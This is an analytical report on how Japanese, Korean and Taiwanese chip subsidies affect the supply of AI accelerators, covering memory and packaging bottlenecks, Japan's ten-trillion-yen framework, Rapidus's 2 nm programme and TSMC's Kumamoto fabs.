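# Chip subsidies in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan and their effect on the supply of AI chips

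## What goes into an AI chip, and what do the three countries make?

An AI accelerator is a processor for training and running AI models. Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, design most accelerators and pay other companies to manufacture them, mostly in East Asia. Factories in Taiwan make the logic chips that do the calculating and join them to memory, South Korean companies make most of the memory, and Japanese companies supply many of the materials and machines that the factories use.

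All three governments support their chip industries with grants, tax credits, share purchases, loans and public works, for reasons that include exports, jobs and national security. The effect on AI deserves separate attention because the supply of computing power partly determines how fast AI improves, and some forecasters include it in their models. Judging that effect requires knowing what goes into an accelerator and which parts are in short supply.

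### From design to finished accelerator

Rubin is Nvidia's newest processor for data centres. Nvidia describes it as two logic dies (a die is a single piece of patterned silicon) that work as one processor, with 336 billion transistors and up to 288 gigabytes of memory beside them. According to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*, each logic die measures around 800 square millimetres, close to the largest area a lithography machine can expose in one shot. Wccftech counts eight sites for memory stacks. Each stack is 12 dies high, so a full Rubin has 96 memory dies and two logic dies.

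Nvidia's engineers lay out a chip's circuits for one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology named in nanometres. A smaller number means denser and more efficient chips. Rubin's node is 3 nm. Choosing a node ties the designer to a manufacturer for years. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that learning a foundry's technology, testing it and bringing it to volume production takes about five years.

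A foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, then produces the logic dies. In its factory, or fab, machines coat a 300 mm silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it with extreme ultraviolet light, etch the pattern into the surface, and repeat the cycle for dozens of layers. A wafer has room for roughly 65 dies of Rubin's size, enough for about 32 accelerators if none are faulty. Improving the yield (the share of dies that work) therefore increases output, as a new fab does.

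The research group Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, controls about 90% of the world's chip production at advanced nodes. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* puts its share of the advanced logic chips in AI servers at more than 90%. Most of TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan, and it is expanding a site in Arizona. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States account for most of the remaining advanced production. Japan does not yet make advanced logic chips in volume, but Rapidus, a new state-backed company, and TSMC, at its second fab in Kumamoto, both aim to start by 2028.

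The memory comes from other factories. DRAM is the main working memory of computers, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked DRAM. The maker thins the dies, runs vertical connections through them and stacks them on a base die, so that data can reach the processor over thousands of short wires at once. Only three companies make HBM in quantity. Two are South Korean, and together they had more than four-fifths of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. SK hynix had 50%, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint, reported by the Korean news site iNews24 in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026).

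It is less certain whether Samsung or SK hynix leads in HBM. The investment bank Bernstein thinks Samsung moved ahead in the third quarter, with HBM sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion for SK hynix (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Bernstein inferred those figures from regional export statistics, which is a fairly indirect method. The two Korean companies took two-thirds of third-quarter revenue from DRAM of all kinds: Samsung had 37.8% and SK hynix 28.7%, while Micron had 20.6%, according to TrendForce figures reported in 박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. Company shares are an imperfect guide to where DRAM is made, because Micron makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan and in Hiroshima, Japan.

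Advanced packaging joins the logic dies to the memory. TSMC's main method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. TSMC then mounts the interposer on a substrate that connects it to the circuit board. TSMC controls essentially all CoWoS capacity, and according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. Mistakes in packaging are expensive because they can ruin both good logic dies and good memory. By Epoch AI's timings, the logic dies leave the fab about 16 weeks before the finished product ships and are packaged about 8 weeks before. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, then build the accelerators into servers.

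Japan mainly supplies the materials and machines used to make AI chips, and makes hardly any of the finished parts. Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO make roughly half of the world's blank silicon wafers. Japanese chemical companies make most of the light-sensitive film for advanced lithography, and Tokyo Electron makes nearly all of the machines that apply and develop it in extreme-ultraviolet lines. Disco is the leading maker of the grinding and cutting tools that HBM makers need to thin their dies. Ajinomoto supplies almost all of the insulating film, ABF, in the substrates under advanced processors. By commonly cited estimates, now several years old, Japanese companies have about a third of world sales of chipmaking equipment and about half of chip materials. A stoppage in Japan would therefore affect fabs in Taiwan and South Korea within months.

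Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of what the four American designers spent on components in the last quarter of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024. Packaging made up 15%, logic dies 13% and everything else about 10%. Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory accounted for around $20 billion of the increase. The logic dies in which Taiwan has its near-monopoly are a small part of the cost, but every accelerator needs them.

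### Why the scarcest part sets the total

An accelerator needs all of its parts in fixed proportions, so output in any period is the smallest of three numbers:

accelerators = min (logic dies ÷ dies per accelerator, HBM ÷ HBM per accelerator, packaging capacity ÷ capacity per accelerator)

Suppose that in some month the world has enough logic dies for 1.2 million accelerators, enough packaging for 1.1 million and enough HBM for 1 million. Only 1 million accelerators can be made, and a new logic fab would not change that. Five per cent more HBM would add 50,000 accelerators, but 20% more would add only 100,000, because packaging would then be the limit. State support for a chip factory can therefore increase the supply of AI chips a lot or not at all, depending on what the factory makes and what else is scarce when it opens.

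The formula is strict only in the short run. Designers can put less memory on each chip, memory makers can move production lines between HBM and ordinary DRAM, and AI companies can outbid phone makers for wafers. Outbidding mattered a good deal in 2025. Epoch AI calculated that the four big designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM that year, but only about 12% of its wafers at 3 to 5 nm. Most advanced wafers still went into phones, computers and networking equipment, so a designer willing to pay could get more. No designer could do the same with HBM or CoWoS, because AI was already nearly the whole market for them.

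The main constraint on AI chip production was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, then HBM as TSMC expanded its packaging capacity. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027 and leading-edge wafers to become a more serious constraint as chips such as Rubin moved to 3 nm.

By late 2026 all three were short, though not equally. In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, an article for the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, that TSMC could not meet demand for 3 nm wafers, 2 nm wafers or packaging. Wei had said in July that packaging was tight enough to limit the growth of TSMC's customers. Yet packaging is also the input that has grown fastest. TrendForce figures in TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* showed the gap between CoWoS demand and supply on course to shrink from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end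 of the year.

| End of year | CoWoS capacity, wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (projected) | 120,000–140,000 |
| 2027 (market talk; year, not year-end) | at least 200,000 |
| 2028 (reported plan) | 260,000 |

Epoch AI compiled the figures up to 2025 from industry estimates, because TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. The projection for 2026 is TrendForce's. The last two rows are less reliable. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributes the first to market chatter, and *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) took the second from a Taiwanese news site. Even with a wide margin of error, capacity has roughly doubled every year since 2023, partly because packaging lines can be built quickly. Chen gives lead times of seven to nine months for the equipment,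 whereas a new fab takes years to build.

Buyers of DRAM memory, by contrast, paid several times more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier for almost the same quantity. Revenue rose 369% to nearly $200 billion, while shipments measured in bits grew only about 4%, according to Counterpoint figures in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Counterpoint expects most of the important new memory fabs to start production only in 2028.

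HBM also increasingly competes with ordinary DRAM for space in existing fabs. AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own need more general-purpose processors alongside the accelerators, and those processors use ordinary DRAM. Counterpoint found that the ratio of accelerators to general-purpose processors in cloud AI systems had narrowed from 4:1 to 2:1. Based on Bernstein's estimates and TrendForce's totals, HBM brought in only about an eighth of the two Korean companies' DRAM revenue in the third quarter. 권, citing TrendForce's analysis, reported that SK hynix switched some of its capacity to ordinary server and low-power memory when customers were slow to approve its newest HBM. Adding DRAM capacity in South Korea would therefore not necessarily increase HBM supply by the same amount.

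The evidence suggests that memory and 3 nm wafers are the inputs most likely to limit accelerator output through 2027, with packaging close behind and catching up. This ranking is uncertain and could change again before a fab begun today makes its first chip.

### TSMC's spending as a yardstick

One company's budget helps put state support for chips in perspective. TSMC (2026) put its capital spending, meaning what it spends in a year on buildings and equipment, at $40.9 billion for 2025. It first planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026. In July it raised that to $60–64 billion, with 70–80% going to advanced process nodes, about 10% to specialty technologies, and 10–20% to packaging, testing, mask making and other items. It confirmed the range in October. TSMC had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, according to 张's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*.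 That leaves at least $19 billion for the final quarter, more than in any earlier quarter of the year.

The middle of TSMC's range, $62 billion, is about $1.2 billion a week. At mid-2026 exchange rates of roughly 159 yen, 1,480 won and 32 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar, it equals ¥9.9 trillion, ₩92 trillion or NT$2 trillion. Japan's ten-trillion-yen support package, which runs over several years, is about as large as one year of TSMC's investment. Analysts' average forecast for TSMC's 2027 spending is $75 billion, and the bank UBS expects $90 billion.

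Wei told investors in October that TSMC plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and another five or six abroad, according to 张's transcript in *台积电法说会*. TSMC is building or fitting out about 20 sites at once, compared with its usual four or five. Its 2 nm capacity should more than double in 2027. It is also adding 3 nm capacity, although it normally stops expanding a node once it has reached its target. A new 3 nm fab in Tainan should begin volume production in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, a second in Tainan in the first half of 2028, and one in Kumamoto during 2028. Meanwhile, TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment in Taiwan to make 3 nm chips.

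Asked in July about rivals with government backing, Wei said that TSMC received government support too, and that a lot of money was nice to have but technology, manufacturing and customers' trust mattered more. Wei heads the market leader, so he has an interest in saying this, but TSMC did hold NT$4 trillion ($126 billion) in cash and securities at the end of September, enough to pay for two years of investment at the 2026 rate.

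### Five forms of state support

Governments help chipmakers in five main ways. They give grants, which the company does not have to repay. They offer tax credits, which let the company subtract part of what it invests from its tax bill. They take equity, which means buying shares in the company. They make loans, or guarantee a private lender's loan by promising to repay it if the company fails to. They also provide infrastructure for a fab, such as land, roads, water and power lines.

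Announcements often add these together into one large total, which is a poor guide to what the state will spend. A grant of 100 costs the state 100. A guarantee of 100 costs it nothing unless the company defaults. If the chance of default is 5% and the state would then lose 60, the expected cost is 3. A loan of 100 at two percentage points below the market rate costs about 2 a year in lost interest, provided the company repays it. Shares bought for 100 may end up worth 300 or nothing. A 20% tax credit costs 20 for every 100 the company invests, but some announcements also count the company's 100. On these assumptions, a programme with a grant, a guarantee and a ten-year loan of 100 each has a headline value of 300 and an expected cost of a little over 120.

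The value of the support also depends on the company. A loan guarantee is worth almost nothing to TSMC, but it can determine whether a start-up without revenue is able to build, because no bank would lend to it otherwise. A grant to a company that had already decided to build the fab raises its profits without increasing the supply of chips.

The size of a subsidy programme is therefore a poor guide to its effect on how many AI chips the world gets and when. That effect depends on what the companies would have built without the subsidy, and on whether the extra factories make a part that is still scarce when they open.

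## What is in Japan's ten-trillion-yen package, and what can Rapidus make?

In November 2024 Japan's government promised more than ¥10 trillion ($63 billion) of support for chips and AI by the end of fiscal 2030, in March 2031. The programme, called the AI and Semiconductor Industrial Base Strengthening Framework, funds research and fabs, buys shares in companies and guarantees loans. Its biggest beneficiary is Rapidus, a start-up that wants to make 2 nm logic chips on the northern island of Hokkaido. The state had committed about ¥2.6 trillion ($16 billion) to Rapidus by mid-2026, and the company has not yet begun commercial production.

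### What the ten trillion yen consists of

Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba announced the plan on 11 November 2024 (The Japan Times, 2024), and the cabinet adopted it eleven days later. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which runs Japan's chip subsidies, splits the total into two parts in its summary of the 2025 bill that put the plan into law. About ¥6 trillion ($38 billion) is for grants and commissioned research, and at least ¥4 trillion ($25 billion) is for financial support, including share purchases and guarantees for bonds and bank loans. How much of the financial support the state gets back depends largely on whether Rapidus succeeds.

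The government hopes the ten-trillion-yen framework will lead to more than ¥50 trillion ($314 billion) of public and private investment over ten years, and the draft plan put the total economic effect at about ¥160 trillion ($1 trillion), according to Mobile World Live. These figures often appear beside the ten trillion, but neither is a total for state spending.

The 2025 law lets the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under METI, buy shares in a chipmaker, give it buildings and machines in exchange for shares, and guarantee its debts. To qualify, a company must win an open competition and make high-speed chips that Japan does not yet produce reliably. METI chose Rapidus in November 2025. The agency can also guarantee the debts of computing companies that buy large AI servers, so some of the financial support may go toward using AI chips rather than making them.

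Some of the money can come from bridge bonds, which the government sells to raise cash now against income it expects later. It can repay them from a state investment account, whose income includes dividends on government-held shares in companies such as NTT and Japan Tobacco. Money also comes from the energy budget and from unspent funds in METI's older subsidy programs.

By April 2026, the framework's budgets came to ¥3.29 trillion ($21 billion), according to a METI briefing for its subcommittee on next-generation semiconductors.

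| Budget | Total, ¥ billion | Largest items, ¥ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, supplementary | 1,463 | Chip and AI research 992; advanced fabs 471 |
| Fiscal 2025, regular | 333 | Chip and AI research 162; shares in Rapidus 100 |
| Fiscal 2025, supplementary | 253 | Chip and AI research 154; chip design and manufacturing 99 |
| Fiscal 2026, regular | 1,239 | Chip and AI research 674; AI models for robots 387; shares in Rapidus 150 |
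| Total | 3,287 | |

That is about a third of the promised minimum, budgeted over the first three of seven years. Some of the money is for things other than chips, including ¥387 billion ($2.4 billion) for AI models for robots, one of the largest items in the table.

When the cabinet approved the fiscal 2026 budget, Yang reported in *Japan quadruples chip and physical AI spending, deepens state backing for Rapidus* that METI's funding for chips and AI would nearly quadruple. This is true of the regular budgets, which rose from ¥333 billion to ¥1,239 billion. But Japan often pays for chip programmes through supplementary budgets, which parliament passes partway through the year, and most of the apparent increase was funding moved from these to the regular budget. When each regular budget is added to the supplementary one before it, the total fell by about 17%, from ¥1.80 trillion to ¥1.49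 trillion.

The framework also overlaps with an older programme. Since fiscal 2021, METI has budgeted about ¥2.2 trillion ($14 billion) to subsidise advanced fabs, including TSMC's in Kumamoto and Micron's in Hiroshima, according to its September 2025 policy overview. Only the most recent ¥471 billion of that belongs to the framework, so adding the two totals would count that amount twice.

The government is likely to provide more money. In October 2026 it declared the five years from fiscal 2027 a period of concentrated investment in AI, chips and other strategic industries, according to the Global Times's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026). METI wants sales of chips made in Japan to rise from about ¥5 trillion in 2020 to ¥15 trillion ($94 billion) in 2030 and ¥40 trillion ($252 billion) in 2040.

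### A 2 nm process from IBM

Eight Japanese companies founded Rapidus in 2022: Toyota, Denso, Sony, NTT, NEC, SoftBank, Kioxia and the bank MUFG. They invested little at first. The company's total paid-in capital, minus its 2026 share sales, is only about ¥7 billion ($46 million). Rapidus licensed its 2 nm technology from IBM, which had shown a 2 nm test chip in 2021 but no longer runs fabs. The licence therefore gave Rapidus a transistor design and a way to build it, but no experience of mass-producing it.

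At 2 nm, chipmakers change the shape of the transistor. In earlier generations, the gate, which switches the current on and off, covers three sides of an upright fin of silicon. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds each of several thin, horizontal sheets of silicon. This gives it better control of the current, so less power leaks when the transistor is off. The new transistor is also harder to make, because the fab has to build a stack of alternating layers, etch away every other layer and fill the tiny gaps with gate material.

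Rapidus started a pilot line in Chitose, Hokkaido, in April 2025, and its first 2 nm transistors worked that July. In May 2026 the industry association JEITA counted the prototype as a success in *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略* (2026). METI's outside reviewers had also been satisfied, so the ministry approved another ¥631.5 billion ($4.0 billion) for research in April.

A working processor is much harder to make than a working transistor, however. The usual next step is SRAM, the fast memory built into every processor. A standard SRAM cell stores one bit with six closely matched transistors, and a large processor has hundreds of millions of these cells or more. Small variations that would not matter in a single transistor can stop a cell from holding its bit. In November 2026, Shilov wrote in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* that Rapidus had working transistors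 but was finding memory cells considerably harder. Other reports that month said the company had missed a summer target for SRAM and its yields were improving slowly. Rapidus replied that its research was confidential and that it still aimed to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026).

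On 3 December Rapidus split that target into separate dates for standard and AI chips. Standard chips should still enter production between October 2027 and March 2028, probably in small numbers, and AI chips will follow in fiscal 2028 or later. Rapidus had also planned to release two process design kits during fiscal 2026. A design kit contains the rules, models and ready-made circuit blocks that engineers need to lay out a chip for a particular process. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the standard kit, for cars and robots, should now arrive early in 2027, and the high-performance kit, for AI data centres, around 2028.

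Rapidus blames the delay on its customers' rising demands. A spokesperson said that chip designers kept asking for higher specifications because AI was advancing so fast, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026). The Global Times relayed a report by the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei that Rapidus had not solved all the difficulties of stable mass production and that its SRAM memory cells were well behind schedule. Both explanations can be true, but the SRAM reports came three weeks before Rapidus announced the delay, which suggests that changing customer requests were not the only cause.

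Rapidus plans to move from 2 nm to 1.4 nm, and some of the state's money already pays for 1.4 nm research. According to METI's June 2026 briefing, TSMC has announced two variants of its own 1.4 nm generation, one of which is for AI and due in volume production in 2029. Rapidus may therefore still be increasing its output of 2 nm AI chips when TSMC, the market leader, is a generation ahead.

Rapidus also intends to package chips. *Rapidus links 2nm chips, HBM and advanced packaging in AI foundry strategy* (Li, 2026) describes a plan to connect design, wafer processing, packaging and testing in one system. METI approved ¥631.5 billion in April, including ¥117 billion ($740 million) for packaging and related steps. Rapidus does not make HBM, so a customer building an AI accelerator would still need memory from one of the three HBM makers.

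### ¥2.6 trillion from the state, and the money still to find

News reports give different totals for state support to Rapidus, depending on whether they include share purchases and planned funding as well as research money. 吳 (2026), in *日本Rapidus獲政府2.3兆日圓力挺 挑戰2奈米晶片盼重振半導體榮光*, counts ¥2.354 trillion of research support. TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026) gives ¥2.6 trillion, which includes the ¥250 billion of shares the state bought in February and June 2026.

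| State support for Rapidus | ¥ billion | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Research money decided by early 2025 | 920 | 5.8 |
| Research money for fiscal 2025 | about 803 | 5.0 |
| Research money for fiscal 2026 | 631.5 | 4.0 |
| Shares bought in 2026 | 250 | 1.6 |
| **Committed so far** | **about 2,604** | **16.4** |
| Research money under consideration for fiscal 2027 | about 300 | 1.9 |
| Further shares planned, fiscal 2027–2029 | 400 | 2.5 |
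| **Total with plans** | **about 3,300** | **20.8** |

The first figure comes from JIPDEC's *令和7年度 経済産業省デジタル関連施策について* (2025), a report on a METI seminar. The second is the total minus the other research awards. If everything after the first row came from the framework's budgets, Rapidus has taken about half of their ¥3.29 trillion.

The newest part of the package is a plan for the state to buy ¥400 billion more in Rapidus shares. METI disclosed the plan on 19 October 2026 to the Fiscal System Council, which advises the finance minister, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026). METI has asked for ¥150 billion in the fiscal 2027 budget and hopes for another ¥150 billion in fiscal 2028 and ¥100 billion in fiscal 2029. This would bring the state's total investment in shares to ¥650 billion ($4.1 billion).

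The shares are meant to make banks more willing to lend. Shareholders bear a company's losses first, so lenders are safer when shares pay for more of the factory. Rapidus had raised ¥425 billion ($2.7 billion) from all its shareholders by June. If it borrowed ¥2 trillion ($12.6 billion) on top of that, shares would make up about 18% of the total and loans 82%. If the factory then lost a quarter of its value, the lenders would be short by 7% of its original cost. The state's extra ¥400 billion would raise the portion funded by shares to about 29%. If private investors also supplied the ¥1 trillion ($6.3 billion) expected under METI's plan, that portion would reach about 45%, and the lenders would lose nothing from the same fall in value. Shares also require no interest or repayment during the years before a fab earns money.

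Private investment is far short of ¥1 trillion. In February 2026, 32 companies put in ¥167.6 billion ($1.1 billion), more than the ¥130 billion METI says it had expected. According to Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026), the investors included Canon, Fujitsu, NTT, SoftBank and Sony, but also the state-owned Development Bank of Japan. Some have business reasons to invest besides the return on their shares. Canon sells chipmaking machines, and Fujitsu is a likely customer.

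METI's plan for funding Rapidus through fiscal 2031 adds up to ¥6.3 trillion ($40 billion), not counting income from sales. It consists of ¥3.3 trillion from the state, a hoped-for ¥1 trillion from private shareholders and at least ¥2 trillion in private loans. The total is more than the roughly ¥5 trillion ($31 billion) usually quoted as the cost of bringing Rapidus to mass production, and about two-thirds of what TSMC is investing in 2026 alone.

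METI also plans to guarantee some of the loans, so the state would carry part of the risk. If it guaranteed the full ¥2 trillion, the chance of default were one in four, and lenders could recover 40% of their money after a default, the expected cost would be ¥300 billion ($1.9 billion), about as much as another year of research support.

The government's shares in Rapidus normally carry only 11.5% of the votes, so that managers can decide quickly. The government also holds a golden share, which lets it veto important decisions on grounds such as economic security. If Rapidus ran into serious financial trouble, the government could raise its voting rights to as much as 60%, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt invests more in chipmaker Rapidus* (2026).

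### How many wafers, and for whom?

METI's funding plan contains no figure for wafers per month or for yield, and Rapidus keeps its technical results confidential. But the budget gives a rough upper limit on capacity. METI's April briefing cites press reports that three new 2 nm fabs for TSMC in Tainan would cost about NT$900 billion ($28 billion) and process perhaps 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. That is $470–625 million for every 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity. The shares and loans in Rapidus's plan total about ¥3.65 trillion ($23 billion). If Rapidus spent all of it on building capacity, as efficiently as TSMC, it could process 37,000 to 49,000 wafers a month.

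Actual capacity will probably be lower, because Rapidus also has to cover research on 1.4 nm, years of early losses and the mistakes of a first-time manufacturer, although state research money has already paid for some of the equipment in Chitose. Capacity of 20,000 to 40,000 wafers a month in the early 2030s looks like a good outcome, with far less in fiscal 2027 and 2028. For comparison, the same briefing cites estimates of 20,000 a month for the fab that Samsung is building in Taylor, Texas, and possibly 50,000 if Samsung finds enough customers.

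Rapidus hopes to attract customers by charging around $20,000 a wafer, less than TSMC charges (Shilov, 2026, *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC*). The cost of each working die also depends on yield, the share of dies that work. A wafer holds about 65 dies the size of those in Nvidia's Rubin. If 60% of them work, each good die costs about $510. If only 30% work, each costs over $1,000, compared with about $770 from a rival that charges $30,000 a wafer and has a 60% yield.

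METI plans for Rapidus's operating cash flow to turn positive in fiscal 2029, followed by positive free cash flow and a stock market listing in fiscal 2031. At $20,000 each, 5,000 wafers a month would bring in $1.2 billion (¥190 billion) a year, less than a tenth of the loans Rapidus wants to take out, and 30,000 a month would bring in $7.2 billion (¥1.1 trillion). Nikkei expects large orders to come mainly for the high-performance chips, which Rapidus has just postponed.

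Customers have been slow to commit. After the February share sale, Rapidus's president, Atsuyoshi Koike, said that it was talking to more than 60 companies, most of them foreign, about chips for AI, high-performance computing and robots. He expected some customers to make announcements in the second half of 2026. In July, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) found that no customer had committed to buying in volume. The company's spokesperson was still referring to "potential customers" in December.

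Rapidus's most likely early orders come from companies that the Japanese state also supports. gmt8press' *The Japanese government will provide additional support of over 600 billion yen* (2026) reports that METI will give Fujitsu and IBM Japan up to ¥76 billion ($480 million) to develop energy-efficient AI chips, which Rapidus is expected to make. gmt8press is a news aggregator and a weak source. Orders from the two companies would help Rapidus find faults and raise its yield, but they would be weaker evidence of whether it can win customers without subsidies.

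### The argument over Rapidus

Supporters of Rapidus argue that the world needs more than one or two companies able to make the most advanced logic chips. TSMC's shortage of 2 nm capacity supports their argument, and demand should keep growing. The bank UBS expects 70–90% of Nvidia's data-centre platforms in 2028 to use 2 nm-class chips. But Rapidus would not be the only alternative to TSMC. Samsung already produces 2 nm chips, Intel has its own advanced process, and Elon Musk's companies have announced a huge fab in Texas with Intel's help. Chip designers could turn to any of these before Rapidus is ready to make AI chips. Switching manufacturers is also slow. If the five-year estimate from TSMC's C.C. Wei is right, few outside customers who start with Rapidus's high-performance kit in 2028 will have many chips to sell before the early 2030s. The wait may be shorter, because Wei is a competitor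 and customers can begin with early versions of a kit.

Rapidus says it will compete on speed. Fabs normally send wafers through some machines in batches. Rapidus plans to process every wafer individually, which lets engineers measure each one, correct mistakes sooner and finish small orders faster. Koike argues that the market is moving towards this model and says Rapidus will put speed ahead of mass production. This could suit companies that need modest numbers of specialised chips, such as those for robots, but it suits AI data centres less well because their owners buy accelerators by the hundred thousand. Rapidus has not yet tested its promised turnaround times on a commercial order.

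The government's main argument is national security. Japanese companies had 50.3% of world chip sales in 1988 and 10.0% in 2019, according to 吳, and Japan now depends on foreign factories for the advanced chips that its carmakers and AI companies need. On this view, Rapidus is insurance and can be worth funding even if it never makes a profit. But the policy is useful only if the fab can produce good chips in meaningful numbers when imports stop, and Rapidus has not shown that it can. The fab would also need foreign machines and software to keep running.

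The finance ministry has been watching the cost since at least April 2024, when it told the Fiscal System Council that Japan had set aside ¥3.9 trillion ($25 billion) for chips in three years, a larger share of its economy than the United States or Germany was spending. As a safeguard, METI has outside experts check Rapidus's progress every year before it releases more research money. But the government will find it politically hard to stop paying after a bad review because of what it has said in public. The industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, has called Rapidus a national project that must succeed, and said in October that Tokyo was ready to support it until it could stand on its own, as Faisal reported.

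The evidence favours the critics on timing. TSMC began volume production of 2 nm chips at the end of 2025, so even if Rapidus meets its new schedule, it will be about two years behind with its standard chips and at least two and a quarter years behind with its AI chips. The evidence is less clear on its longer-term prospects, because it built a fab and working transistors within three years of its founding. Rapidus is the framework's largest project, but it will add almost nothing to the supply of AI chips before fiscal 2028, and probably little before 2030. Any earlier contribution from Japan's subsidies has to come from foreign companies that already know how to make advanced chips.

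## What does Japan get from TSMC in Kumamoto and Micron in Hiroshima?

Nearly nine-tenths of Japan's fund for advanced fabs goes to two foreign companies. TSMC can receive up to ¥1.21 trillion ($7.6 billion) for two fabs in Kumamoto, and Micron up to ¥713 billion ($4.5 billion) for DRAM production in Hiroshima. Until 2026 only Micron's subsidy had much to do with AI. TSMC's first fab makes chips for cars and industrial machines, and the company planned to use older processes in the second too. In October 2026 METI approved a new plan for the second fab to make 3 nm logic chips from December 2028.

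### A fab for carmakers

TSMC founded its Japanese subsidiary, Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing (JASM), in 2021 with support from Sony's chip division, according to Digi Bangla Tech's *TSMC Boosts Advanced Semiconductor Capacity*, citing Reuters. The car-parts maker Denso took a stake soon after, and Toyota followed. Under the 2024 plan, TSMC holds about 86.5% of the shares, Sony 6%, Denso 5.5% and Toyota 2%. The three Japanese partners also need the chips. Sony pairs its image sensors with logic chips, and a shortage of cheap, older chips stopped car production lines in 2021.

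METI approved TSMC's first Kumamoto fab in June 2022 and granted up to ¥476 billion ($3.0 billion) towards its cost of about $8.6 billion. METI's summary of the plan lists a capacity of 55,000 wafers a month, at 22 to 28 nm and 12 to 16 nm, mainly for Japanese customers. *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab* (Tseng and Shih, 2026) reports that the first fab began mass production in late 2024 and chiefly serves the car and industrial sectors. It was fully back to normal by 4 August 2026 after an earthquake (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake*, 2026).

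Japan approved the second fab in February 2024, with a grant of up to ¥732 billion ($4.6 billion). METI's summary describes a fab that would make 48,000 wafers a month at 6 and 12 nm, plus 15,000 at 40 nm that the state would not subsidise. TSMC expected to spend $13.9 billion, of which $12.2 billion qualified for support. It expected to ship the first chips in the last quarter of 2027. At the exchange rates of the time, both grants covered about 40% of the qualifying cost of their fabs. The legal limit is half, according to NEDO, the state agency that pays the grants.

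In return, TSMC must keep producing for at least ten years and try to raise output when chips are scarce. If the Japanese government asks, TSMC must also discuss in good faith whether it can supply more to Japanese customers. These obligations are fairly weak, since none of them guarantees Japan a set number of wafers. JASM also promised to buy its blank wafers mainly from suppliers in Japan, and to aim to buy at least half of its indirect materials from companies that make or process them there, including foreign-owned ones.

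The law defines advanced chips broadly. It covers logic chips whose most tightly packed wires have centres no more than 100 nm apart. That includes 28 nm chips, which TSMC first made in volume in 2011. An applicant must also be able to make FinFETs, the transistors with an upright fin that chipmakers used before gate-all-around designs. But METI applies this requirement to the company, so the subsidised fab itself can make older transistors.

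### The decision of October 2026

TSMC changed its plans because demand for car chips was weak and demand for AI chips was strong, according to TrendForce (2026). In February 2026 C.C. Wei told Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi that the second fab would make 3 nm chips, and Takaichi offered financial support (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC to make advanced 3nm chips in Japan*, 2026). The Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun expected the cost to rise from $12.2 billion to $17 billion, a figure that TSMC had not confirmed by the end of March.

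METI approved new plans for both fabs on 16 October, according to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026), a Taiwanese agency report that draws on the newspapers Asahi and Nikkei.

| | Original plan | Plan approved in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First fab, process nodes | 22–28 nm and 12–16 nm | 22–28 nm only |
| First fab, wafers per month | 55,000 | 45,000 |
| Second fab, process nodes | 6 and 12 nm (plus unsubsidised 40 nm) | 3 nm |
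| Second fab, wafers per month | 48,000 (plus 15,000 at 40 nm) | 6,000 in a first phase |
| Second fab, start | Shipments from October–December 2027 | Production from December 2028 |

Subsidised capacity at TSMC's two Kumamoto fabs falls by about half, from 103,000 wafers a month to 51,000, and the second fab starts about a year later than planned. The first fab will no longer make any FinFETs. METI says capacity at the second fab was cut so much because TSMC will make higher-performance products there.

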